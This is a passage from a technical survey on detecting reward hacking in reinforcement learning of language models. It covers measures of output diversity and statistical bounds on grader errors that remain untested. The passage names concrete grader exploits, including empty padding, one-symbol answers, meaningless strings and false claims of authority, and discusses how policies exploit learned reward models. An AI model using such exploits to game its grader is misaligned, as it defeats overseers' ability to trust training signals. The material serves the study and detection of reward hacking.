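A larger pool helped up to about 1,000 outputs and made almost no difference beyond that. This is the best available evidence that old outputs improve a grader, since only the pool's size changed. The leveling off may mean that one Hacker produced no new kinds of exploit beyond that point, or that the Auditor had learned all it could.

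*DACE* (2026), a method for training models to resist harmful requests, similarly mixes new attacks with archived ones and favors those that still seem likely to succeed, based on its records. A pool can also be used to train the policy. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) stores varied solutions and trains the policy on them again only when it has become less likely than the base model to produce them.

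All of these pools come from a single training run, so they contain only what that run produced. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains its reward model on texts by 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of another model. The researchers shortened some of the models' repetitive loops instead of filtering them out. A grader trained on such failures from many models depends less on its current policy to supply them. But none of those models was trained to exploit this grader, and the adversarial policies in Adv-RM found errors that ordinary policies rarely reached.

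## Measuring how varied a policy's outputs are

Some of the methods above that rewarded or preserved variety measured it differently. One used answer length, and another compared which programs passed each test. A policy can look varied by one measure and collapsed by another. Judging whether a quiet run tested its grader requires a measure that falls when the policy stops producing the kinds of output the grader might get wrong.

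### Why average scores miss a collapse

Accuracy, mean reward and the on-policy error rate are all averages over single outputs, whereas diversity is a property of a group of outputs. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it over independent responses to the same prompt. Suppose six of eight responses are correct, each using a different method. If all six are replaced with copies of one of them, diversity falls but accuracy is still 75%.

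In their preliminary experiment, ten responses from the base version of Llama-3-8B fell into 8.13 groups of equivalent meaning on average, with a mean reward of 1.28. The version trained to follow instructions averaged only 2.58 groups but had a mean reward of 7.62. A developer who tracked only the reward would miss the drop in diversity. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a similar case from another researcher's work, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) reports that training against a verifier reliably made programs more correct, but its effect on how similar the programs were to each other varied across models and datasets.

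The on-policy error rate has the same weakness. A hundred copies of one accepted error raise it as much as a hundred different errors would, and a rate of zero does not show how many kinds of output the grader judged correctly.

### Token entropy

Token entropy is the cheapest measure of variety because it uses only the next-token probabilities that the policy computes anyway. For a response of T tokens it is

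H_token = (1/T) · Σ H( π(· | x, earlier tokens) ), summed over the T positions.

Token entropy does not distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two solutions. Suppose a policy always gives the same 40-token explanation but picks at random between two synonyms at 20 positions. It can produce about a million different texts, all with the same meaning, and its token entropy is 20 × 0.69 / 40, or 0.35. A second policy uses its first token to pick at random between two unrelated answers, and after that every token is fixed. Its token entropy is 0.69 / 40, or 0.017, which is about the level Jin and colleagues measured in a collapsed GRPO run. Yet its outputs can have two different meanings, while the first policy's all have one.

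A fall in token entropy can also be harmless. *BODHI* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning had much lower entropy at maze positions where only one next step makes sense. At such positions, the policy makes fewer mistakes without losing any valid alternatives.

Token entropy gives some information about how diverse outputs are in meaning, but how much depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found that fine-tuning nearly tripled the correlation between entropy per token and diversity of meaning, after controlling for model family, task, prompt and output length. The same entropy may therefore indicate different amounts of diversity before and after fine-tuning.

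### Shared words and embedding distance

Lexical measures need only the text of the responses. Distinct-n is

distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences,

counted over the whole group. Self-BLEU is the average overlap between each response and the rest:

self-BLEU = (1/n) · Σ BLEU(yᵢ, all other responses),

where BLEU measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a set of reference texts. A high self-BLEU therefore means low variety.

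Both measures count paraphrases as diversity. Eight statements of the same fact in entirely different words would have a distinct-1 of nearly 1. Cheng and colleagues point out that distinct-n also depends on length, because longer texts inevitably reuse a limited vocabulary. If training makes responses longer, the score can fall even when the ideas are just as varied.

To test whether a measure detects variety of content, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had crowdworkers write sets of responses with either similar or different content, and encouraged them to vary their wording in both cases. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that measures based on word overlap worked well on high-quality text, but their accuracy fell sharply on low-quality text, sometimes below 40%. Measures based on content stayed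 accurate on both. The inaccuracy of word-overlap measures on low-quality text is a drawback for studying graders, because many known exploits are low-quality text, such as meaningless strings.

Embedding models turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings usually have vectors that point in similar directions. The mean embedding distance of a group is

D = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses,

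where eᵢ is the vector for response i. This handles paraphrase better than counting words does, but the average hides how the responses are arranged. Two tight, unrelated groups of four have a mean distance of 0.57, and so do eight responses that all differ from each other by 0.57. Long responses cause a further problem, because many embedding methods average over the whole text and so dilute the differences.

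### Counting meanings

Semantic entropy first sorts responses into clusters with the same meaning, then measures how evenly the policy's probability is spread over the clusters:

H_semantic = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over clusters c.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) measures variety with semantic entropy. The method puts two responses in the same cluster if a language model judges that each implies the other, then adds up the probabilities of the responses in each cluster. Of several measures compared with human judgments of which model had the broader ideas on 50 practical problems, semantic entropy agreed best.

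| Measure | Agreement with human judgments (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.49 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.37 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.35 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.34 |

A κ of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so even the best measure agrees only moderately with people.

Weighting sampled responses by their probability can distort the result. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response is 68 times as likely as a 60-token one. A weighted sample of four short responses with one meaning and four long ones with another would then appear to have almost only one meaning, although the policy produced each meaning equally often. Counting each sampled response once avoids this and still accounts for probability, because likely responses appear more often in the sample.

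The definition of a cluster matters even more. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats two mathematical solutions as equivalent if they reach the same final answer. A policy that always answers correctly then has a semantic entropy of zero, however many methods it uses. That definition may suit studies of a grader that checks only the final answer, but a language-model judge also reads the reasoning.

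*BODHI* used a language model to cluster 128 continuations of each of 200 partial texts. With the same number of samples, models trained with reinforcement learning showed less variety of meaning than their counterparts. The sample sizes must match because drawing more samples tends to reveal more clusters.

A simpler approach counts the clusters. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this with a score called distinct_k, the number of clusters among k responses. The benchmark treats two responses as functionally different if someone who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labeled pairs makes this decision (*Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025). *NoveltyBench* tested 20 leading models on prompts with many good answers and found that they were much less varied than human writers. Larger models were often less varied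 than smaller ones from the same family.

The count does not reflect how common each class is or measure quality. To account for quality, *NoveltyBench* has a second score that adds up the quality of only the responses that belong to a new class. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), this score multiplies the weight of each successive response by 0.8 to represent a user's limited patience. A nonsensical response or a classifier mistake can still raise distinct_k.

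### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. It needs n responses and a function k that gives the similarity of any two of them, with a value of 1 for identical responses. These similarities form an n × n matrix K. The score is

Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ),

where λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Eigenvalues here act as the shares of independent patterns in the responses. They sum to 1, so the formula can treat them as probabilities.

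Suppose eight responses express two unrelated meanings, with a similarity of 1 within each meaning and 0 between them. If the responses split 4 and 4, the only nonzero eigenvalues are 4/8 and 4/8, and the score is exp(0.693), or 2. If they split 7 and 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are 7/8 and 1/8, and the score is exp(0.377), or about 1.46. Both sets contain two meanings, but the second scores lower because seven of its eight responses share the same one.

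| Measure | 4 and 4 | 7 and 1 | Eight unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct meanings | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Semantic entropy, each response counted once | 0.69 | 0.38 | 2.08 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 1.46 | 8.00 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In this example, the Vendi score is the exponential of the semantic entropy. It is more useful when similarity is a matter of degree, because it does not require a threshold for deciding which responses have the same meaning. It also distinguishes the two arrangements that share a mean distance of 0.57. The two tight groups score 2, while the eight evenly spaced responses score about 5.3.

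Rare outputs have little influence on the standard score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For the 7 and 1 split, the score of order 0 counts both meanings fully and equals 2, while the score of order 2 is 1.28. Low orders suit grader testing better, because an exploit may matter even if it appears only once. But they are more sensitive to noise, since any slight difference between two near-copies creates another nonzero eigenvalue.

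The computation needed for the score grows with the cube of the number of responses, n, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), so the score is easier to use on small groups than on a whole training run. The score can never exceed n, and its value always depends on the similarity function.

### Topic, intent and variety across prompts

Embedding distance and the Vendi score can both reflect the topic more than the approach. Responses to one prompt share a topic, so their vectors tend to be close even when they take different approaches. If the similarity between the two meanings in the 4 and 4 example were 0.8 instead of 0, the Vendi score would fall from 2 to 1.38, below the 1.46 for the uneven split of unrelated meanings.

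Pooling responses to many prompts creates the opposite problem. Given 100 unrelated prompts with eight responses each, a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt has a Vendi score of 1 within each prompt, but its pooled responses can score 100 because the prompts are varied. A policy that uses the same eight unrelated templates on every prompt scores 8 both within each prompt and when pooled. Pooled scores are therefore a poor way to detect collapse to one solution per problem.

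Variety across prompts still matters, because some exploits work on almost any prompt. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a response of just one symbol could earn reward on many different mathematics problems. If a policy settled on that exploit, its outputs would become much less varied across prompts as well as within each one.

Embeddings can also obscure whether and how a response exploits the grader. Two answers that make the same false claim of authority may be far apart if one is about geometry and the other is about probability. A correct solution and a wrong one with a single altered number may be very close. Comparing only responses to the same prompt reduces the effect of topic but does not make the distance depend on the feature that fools the grader.

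### Novelty

Diversity compares the outputs in a group with each other, while novelty compares one output with those seen earlier. A simple definition is

novelty(y) = smallest distance d(y, z) to any earlier output z.

Averaging over the few nearest earlier outputs makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbor distance to reward variety during training, although it compares each response only with the others in the same group:

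d(yᵢ) = smallest value of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / 2 over the other responses j.

This rewards the response that differs from the rest, but it is a poor summary of a whole group. In the 4 and 4 split, every response has an exact match and scores zero, while in the 7 and 1 split, the single outlier scores 0.5. The average is therefore higher for the group that is closer to collapse.

Novelty and diversity can move in opposite directions. If a policy switches to a new exploit and repeats it in all eight outputs in a group, the group has almost no diversity, but every output is novel compared with earlier outputs. Novelty is therefore a useful supplement for monitoring a grader, because it can flag a new kind of output for gold-labeling even when the average reward looks normal.

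A policy rewarded for variety can learn to produce meaningless text, because such text can also be novel. *Forty Shades of Blue* therefore gives its diversity reward only to responses whose quality score exceeds a threshold, which it sets for each prompt using five responses from the original model. It also penalizes excessive length, switching languages and formatting errors. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model trained with these safeguards gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. But the quality score comes from a reward model, so a poor response that this model wrongly scores above the threshold can still earn the diversity reward.

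### Effective entropy

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that ordinary entropy rewards variety among wrong answers, which vastly outnumber correct ones. Their alternative, effective entropy, counts only outputs that the verifier accepts:

H_eff = −Σ r(y) · π(y | x) · log π(y | x),

where r(y) is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. Their training method, VEPO, adds this quantity to the GRPO objective with a small coefficient. An accepted output receives an extra push proportional to −(1 + log π(y | x)), so the less likely it was, the stronger the push. Rejected outputs get no extra push.

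On six mathematics benchmarks, VEPO raised average accuracy from 48.4% with GRPO to 50.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 58.9% to 61.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary entropy bonus gained only 0.3 points over GRPO for each model. In another comparison on the larger model, token entropy surged late in training with a method called advantage reweighting, while accuracy stalled or fell. Effective entropy was lower than with the ordinary entropy bonus, which suggests that the extra randomness was mostly in wrong answers.

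Effective entropy is not purely a measure of variety. If Z is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, then

H_eff = Z · H(accepted outputs) − Z · log Z,

where H(accepted outputs) is the entropy among the accepted outputs alone. Suppose a policy starts with 100 equally likely correct solutions that together make up 20% of its outputs. Training reduces them to 20 equally likely solutions but raises their total share to 80%. Effective entropy increases from 1.24 to 2.58 even though four-fifths of the solutions have disappeared.

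Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and test variety separately. They took 441 problems on which the GRPO and VEPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter model each had at least eight correct solutions among 32, and compared eight from each. After removing the final answers, they clustered the solutions by strategy, using an embedding model and a distance threshold set with human labels.

| | GRPO | VEPO |
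|---|---|---|
| Distinct strategies per problem | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of the most common strategy | 68% | 61% |

Higher accuracy cannot explain the difference, because both models contributed the same number of correct solutions. The difference also persisted with another embedding model and with solutions of matching length. This is good evidence that VEPO preserves some useful variety, though the gain is modest and applies only to problems that both models could already solve fairly often.

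### When the verifier is the suspect

The main weakness of effective entropy for investigating a grader is that r(y) records the grader's verdict, not the gold label. An error that the grader accepts therefore counts as useful variety, just as a correct solution does. If the policy finds ten new ways to fool the grader, its effective entropy may well rise.

Fu and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which the verifier rejects every correct output with probability α and accepts every wrong one with probability γ. The expected measurement is then

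γ · H_seq + (1 − α − γ) · H_eff,

where H_seq is the ordinary entropy over complete outputs and H_eff is the value that a perfect verifier would give. Suppose H_seq is 100, H_eff is 10, and the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of errors but never rejects a correct output. The expected measurement is 10 + 0.9 × 10, or 19. Nine of those 19 units come from accepted errors. If H_eff were 60, only 4 of 64 units would. The measure is thus least trustworthy when the policy produces few correct outputs, which is also when Lyu and colleagues found exploitation most common.

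Fu and colleagues also trained models with artificial verifier errors. When 10% of wrong answers were accepted, accuracy fell to 46.8% with GRPO and 48.8% with VEPO, so VEPO kept almost all of its advantage. This is reassuring about random errors, but most of the flaws in earlier sections are systematic. A grader that readily accepts one kind of wrong output gives the policy something specific to learn, unlike a grader that accepts all wrong outputs at the same rate. Fu and colleagues state that their formula does not cover verifier errors that depend on the output.

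The VEPO bonus could be especially large for some exploits. Consider a correct solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and a meaningless text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.01. If the grader accepts both, the formula gives the meaningless text an extra push about 46 times as large because it is less likely. But the coefficient keeps the bonus small compared with the main reward, and the policy would have to sample such a text first. Nobody seems to have tested whether VEPO makes exploitation more common when the grader is systematically flawed.

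Even when a verifier checks final answers perfectly, solutions with faulty reasoning can count as variety. In a blinded audit, Fu and colleagues found unsound reasoning in about 7% of the solutions with correct answers. Using gold labels for r(y) would remove the problem to the extent that the labels cover reasoning, but it would require enough gold-labeled outputs to estimate the entropy.

### Variety that matters to the grader

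A grader may respond to features of an output that have little to do with its meaning. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. When the researchers averaged the step scores, they found 47 exploits, all of which added empty padding to a solution whose final number had been changed. Changing the number without adding padding never raised the score. A diversity measure designed to ignore wording would probably treat the padded and unpadded versions as the same solution, and so miss the padding that raised the score. The researchers tested few other changes, so padding may not be the model's only weakness.

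The measures that agree best with human judgments are therefore not always the best for testing a grader. Counting unusual words is a crude way to compare ideas, but it may detect a strange string that fools a language-model judge. For a grader that runs programs, differences in behavior on unusual inputs matter much more than differences in wording. *REI* (2026) separates surface variety from variety of method during training. To measure variety of method, it tracks the number of method families among eight candidates, the entropy over families and the share of the most common family. A similar separation would help in testing graders if the categories included features that might affect the verdict.

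One could also measure variety by comparing the verdicts that several different graders give each output, much as Nunez and Najafirad did when they pruned tests with identical results. This would reveal differences that an embedding misses, but two outputs that fool all the graders for different reasons would still look identical.

No published study appears to have measured whether more diverse outputs lead a policy to find more distinct exploits in its grader. The closest evidence comes from related problems.

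Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, studied image classifiers. They drew 60 random sets of test images at each of several sizes and grouped the misclassified images into distinct faults. Their best diversity measure, the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors, correlated with the number of faults in a set at roughly 0.25 to 0.39. More varied sets tended to find more faults, but variety explained only a small part of the difference between sets. Measures of how many of the classifier's own neurons a test set activated mostly showed no significant correlation with faults. Measuring diversity from the internals of the system under test is therefore not necessarily better than using features from a separate model.

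*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) found no significant correlation between any of six diversity measures and the success rates of seven attack generators. With only seven systems, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. A high success rate may also come from repeating one good attack, so the result does not rule out a link between diversity and the number of different weaknesses found.

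In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question by relating how varied a policy is to how much it exploits a learned grader. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on AI-labeled preference data, each with a different penalty for departing from the original model, and then trained each version against three small reward models. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up how far normalized reward exceeds normalized accuracy, was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. They think this happened because stronger penalties made the policy narrower and easier to push toward the reward models' errors.

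Their data hardly support that explanation. The three versions had nearly identical token entropy before training against the reward models, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the version with the strongest penalty then gained a little. Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The derivation in the paper's appendix also implies that entropy rises with the penalty, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Even if the relation were real, it would concern how much damage a policy's exploitation causes, not how many different flaws it reveals.

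One useful idea in the study is to measure the distance between responses in the reward model's internal representation. This representation is closer than a general embedding to the features the grader uses, but the results for image classifiers are a reason to test the measure before relying on it.

For now, low diversity is more informative than high diversity. If most prompts yield only one or two kinds of output, the grader has been tested on a narrow range of outputs. A high diversity score is harder to interpret because the outputs may vary only in features that the grader ignores. Developers can count outputs with features they already suspect could fool the grader, such as padding, odd formatting or text addressed to the grader, but these counts will miss any weakness nobody has thought to look for.

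## Estimating how much behavior remains untested

A diversity score describes the outputs collected. It does not bound how many accepted errors could remain after a check that finds none, or estimate how much of the policy's behavior the sample missed. Standard statistical methods can do both, but only for the policy that produced the sample. A narrow policy can therefore do well on both estimates while hardly testing the grader.

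### What a clean sample proves

Suppose someone gold-labels n independent outputs and finds no accepted errors. If the on-policy error rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean outputs, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Medical researchers call this 3/n formula the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples, the exact bound differs slightly. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms among 20 components and an exact bound of 13.9%, where 3/n would give 15%. The paper adds that this bound does not cover kinds of component the test left out.

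The bound also depends on how many accepted errors the gold labels catch. If they catch only 80%, the bound from 1,000 outputs rises to 3/800, or about 0.38%. Repeated outputs for the same prompt also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose there are ten outputs for each of 100 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula that Nunez and Najafirad used for correlated tests, these 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.6%.

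A sample of outputs from throughout a training run bounds only the average rate of accepted errors over that run. If a policy made no accepted errors for the first 99% of the run and then made them in 20% of its outputs, its average rate would be 0.2%, within the 0.3% bound.

How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on how likely the test was to reveal a problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a likelihood ratio,

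[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ,

where q₁ is the chance that one trial reveals a problem if the system is unsafe, and q₀ is the same chance if the risk is acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio.

Suppose a developer suspects that a grader always accepts one particular kind of wrong output. If the policy produces that kind 5% of the time, finding no wrongly accepted outputs in a sample of 100 multiplies the odds of the flaw by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the policy produces it once in 10,000 outputs, finding none in a sample of 1,000 multiplies the odds by about 0.90, so the developer should believe in the flaw almost as strongly as before.

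Clean results are thus good evidence against common problems but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run containing one harmful output. For distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the run with one harmful output. For distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%, the run with one harmful output provides 1.7 times as much evidence as the clean run.

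### Carrying the bound to another policy

Let π₁ be the policy that supplied the clean sample and π₂ another policy that answers the same prompts. The second policy's error rate is

E(π₂, g) = Σ π₁(y | x) · [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] · h(x, y) ≤ C · E(π₁, g),

where h marks accepted errors, as before, and C is the largest value of the density ratio π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) over all prompts and outputs. If π₂ makes some outputs up to 100 times likelier, C is 100 and the bound of 0.3% becomes 30%. If π₂ produces an output that π₁ never does, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

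*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves a similar result for models that predict the effects of an agent's actions. In general nobody can improve on the factor C, because all of the error may fall on the outcomes with the largest ratio. The result also holds for a policy chosen with the help of the imperfect model, but it does not bound the ratio for that policy. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since it uses the flawed grader to choose the next policy and may favor the outputs the grader overrates.

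Best-of-n sampling is a simple case in which C has a known limit. It draws n outputs from a reference policy π and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting probabilities, assuming no two outputs have the same score:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Here F(y) is the chance that an output from π scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The two differ by π(y | x), and because both lie between 0 and 1, their nth powers differ by at most n · π(y | x). The density ratio is therefore at most n, so best-of-100 has a C of at most 100.

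The resulting bound can be close to the actual error rate. If 0.3% of the reference policy's outputs are accepted errors and the grader gives them its highest scores, best-of-100 selects an error whenever the 100 outputs include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. The error rate would be lower with a grader that only accepts or rejects. If it accepts 20% of outputs and the procedure picks at random among those, the error rate is about 0.3/20, or 1.5%.

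Reinforcement learning can produce much larger ratios. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, about one in 9,200 outputs from the unseeded starting policy belonged to a known exploit family. If a policy produced only such exploits, C would be at least 9,200, and even a bound of 0.02% on the starting policy would become meaningless.

The ratio is also large when the sample comes from a narrow policy and the grader will be used with a wider one. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, training made tokens before the first operation about 90 times less likely on average. An output with one such token would be 90 times more likely under the checkpoint from the middle of the run than under the final one, and an output with two would be 8,100 times more likely. A clean sample from the end of the run would therefore give almost no assurance that the grader is robust with a policy like the mid-run one.

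An average ratio can give a tighter bound than the maximum when only a few outputs have become much likelier. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the average of π₂/π₁ over outputs drawn from π₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E(π₂, g) ≤ √(coverage coefficient × E(π₁, g)).

Suppose π₂ puts 1% of its probability on outputs that are 100 times as likely under π₂ as under π₁, and the two policies otherwise barely differ. The coefficient is then about 2, and the bound is 7.7% instead of 30%.

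C is hard to establish in practice. Anyone with both models can compute the ratio for a given output, but the outputs with the largest ratios are rare under π₁, so a sample from π₁ usually misses them. The sampling settings alone can also make C infinite. Zhou and Li's procedure excluded the least likely tokens, so a sample drawn that way gives no bound for the same model sampled without the cutoff.

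*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) describes a similar problem for actions such as steering angles. If exploration picks actions from a smooth distribution, each exact action has zero probability, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that always picks one exact action. Averaging over nearby actions can help, but it cannot make up for too little randomness in the situations the agent encounters. Grouping text outputs into kinds can help in a similar way, but it cannot make up for prompts that nobody tried.

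### The share of behavior not yet seen

Once someone has sorted outputs into kinds, the missing mass is the probability that the next output belongs to a kind not yet in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, known as singletons. To see why this works, remove one output at random from the sample. Its kind is absent from the remaining outputs only if it was a singleton, and the chance of that is f₁/n.

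The estimate needs independent samples from a fixed distribution but no assumptions about how many kinds there are or how common each is. For n samples, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give its bias as at most 1/n and its worst-case mean squared error as roughly 0.61/n. The typical error for 1,000 outputs is therefore no more than about 2.5 percentage points. A guarantee that holds with 95% confidence is looser, and the one in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows an error of about 16 points at that sample size.

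*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less bias. Less bias would help little here, because the bias is already at most 0.1 points for 1,000 outputs and most of the error comes from chance.

Very small missing masses are the hardest to estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator has a reliably small relative error for every distribution, so a sample may not distinguish a missing mass of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Over the 5.3 million graded outputs of a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, that would be the difference between about 530 outputs and about five.

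The Chao1 estimate concerns the total number of kinds instead of their probability. If the sample contains S kinds, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimate is

S + f₁² / (2f₂).

If no kind appeared exactly twice, the second term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. For large samples, these formulas closely approximate the full ones in Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applies methods from ecology to software testing. Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total. It is accurate when the rarest kinds are about equally common and the sample is large enough, but too low when there are many more rare kinds than the sample can reveal.

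In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a language model answered the same question 15 times, and its answers fell into six meanings with counts of 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The paper sets the true missing mass at 21%, spread over 21 unseen meanings. Good-Turing estimates the missing mass at 3/15, or 20%, which is nearly right. Chao1 estimates the total number of meanings at 6 + 9/4, or about eight, when there are 27. Someone who relied on Chao1 would conclude that the sample had covered 73% of the meanings, when it had covered only 22%.

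### Why a collapsed policy looks fully tested

Suppose 1,000 outputs from a collapsed policy fall into four kinds with counts of 700, 200, 98 and 2. A wider policy's 1,000 outputs fall into 150 kinds, including 60 that appear once and 30 that appear twice.

| | Collapsed policy | Wider policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen | 4 | 150 |
| Good-Turing missing mass | 0% | 6% |
| Chao1 total number of kinds | 4 | 210 |
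| Estimated coverage of kinds | 100% | 71% |

By either estimate, the collapsed policy looks more fully tested, although its outputs tested the grader on only four kinds, compared with 150 for the wider policy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses another estimator that has the same problem. It multiplies the number of kinds seen by n/(n − f₁), which still gives four for the collapsed policy if no kind appeared exactly once (f₁ = 0).

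Each estimate may be accurate for its own policy. The next output from the collapsed policy will very probably belong to one of the four kinds. But if those kinds make up only 10% of the wider policy's outputs, the collapsed policy's sample leaves the other 90% untested.

Narrowing during training can therefore produce two reassuring trends. As rare kinds of behavior disappear from the samples, the estimated missing mass falls. If some of those kinds were errors that the grader accepted, the on-policy error rate falls too. A developer might take the first trend as independent support for the second, even though narrowing caused both.

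Even for the collapsed policy, some kinds may be missing when the estimate is zero. A kind with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 outputs, yet training at 512 outputs per step would produce it about once every 20 steps. The clean-sample bound of 0.3% also applies, regardless of the coverage estimate.

A sample can also include a kind of output without testing the grader on it thoroughly. If the two outputs in the smallest kind were both wrong and the grader rejected both, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate for that kind would still be 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. The wider policy's sample has this weakness too, since 60 of its kinds appear only once.

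Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) face the same limit in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they search for useful prompt instructions. They collect instructions from the web, a language model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimizer, and use a version of Chao1 to estimate how many remain undiscovered. They state that the estimate covers only what those sources have yet to produce, so it might miss instructions from other sources.

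### What counts as a kind

All of these figures depend on which outputs count as the same kind. If any difference in wording makes a new kind, 1,000 long outputs will probably all be singletons, and the estimated missing mass will be 100%. If all outputs with the same final answer count as one kind, the same 1,000 outputs might include no singletons.

Small changes in how outputs are sorted into kinds can also affect the estimate. Suppose that 60 of the 700 outputs in the collapsed policy's largest kind each contain a different formatting quirk. Counting each quirk as a separate kind raises the missing mass from 0% to 6%, the same as for the wider policy. Mistakenly placing an output in a kind of its own has a similar effect, because it adds a singleton.

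For testing a grader, the most useful kinds separate outputs that the grader might treat differently. Clustering by meaning can hide these differences. For example, it can group the padded solutions described earlier with unpadded ones, so the kind may look covered after a few unpadded examples. A very fine division avoids this but makes almost every output look new, so the estimate no longer helps anyone decide where to test. The estimates are therefore worth computing under several definitions, chosen before looking at the results.

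Coverage is easy to count against a fixed list of kinds of behavior, such as the cells of a grid, but the count leaves out any behavior not on the list.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers have a similar problem. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and checks for errors such as crashes. Even if it finds none, the next input might reveal one, and the chance of this is called the residual risk. Böhme treats each path through the program as a species and uses f₁/n to estimate the chance that the next input follows a new path. If no species mixes inputs that expose an error with inputs that don't, any undiscovered error must belong to an undiscovered species, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the residual risk.

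A single input can also cover many parts of a program at once, so counting every part as its own species can inflate the estimate. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th input enters a long, rarely used section and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

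The same correction would suit graders if developers counted features instead of whole outputs. One answer may contain padding, an odd format and a false claim of authority, all for the first time, but it counts as only one unusual output.

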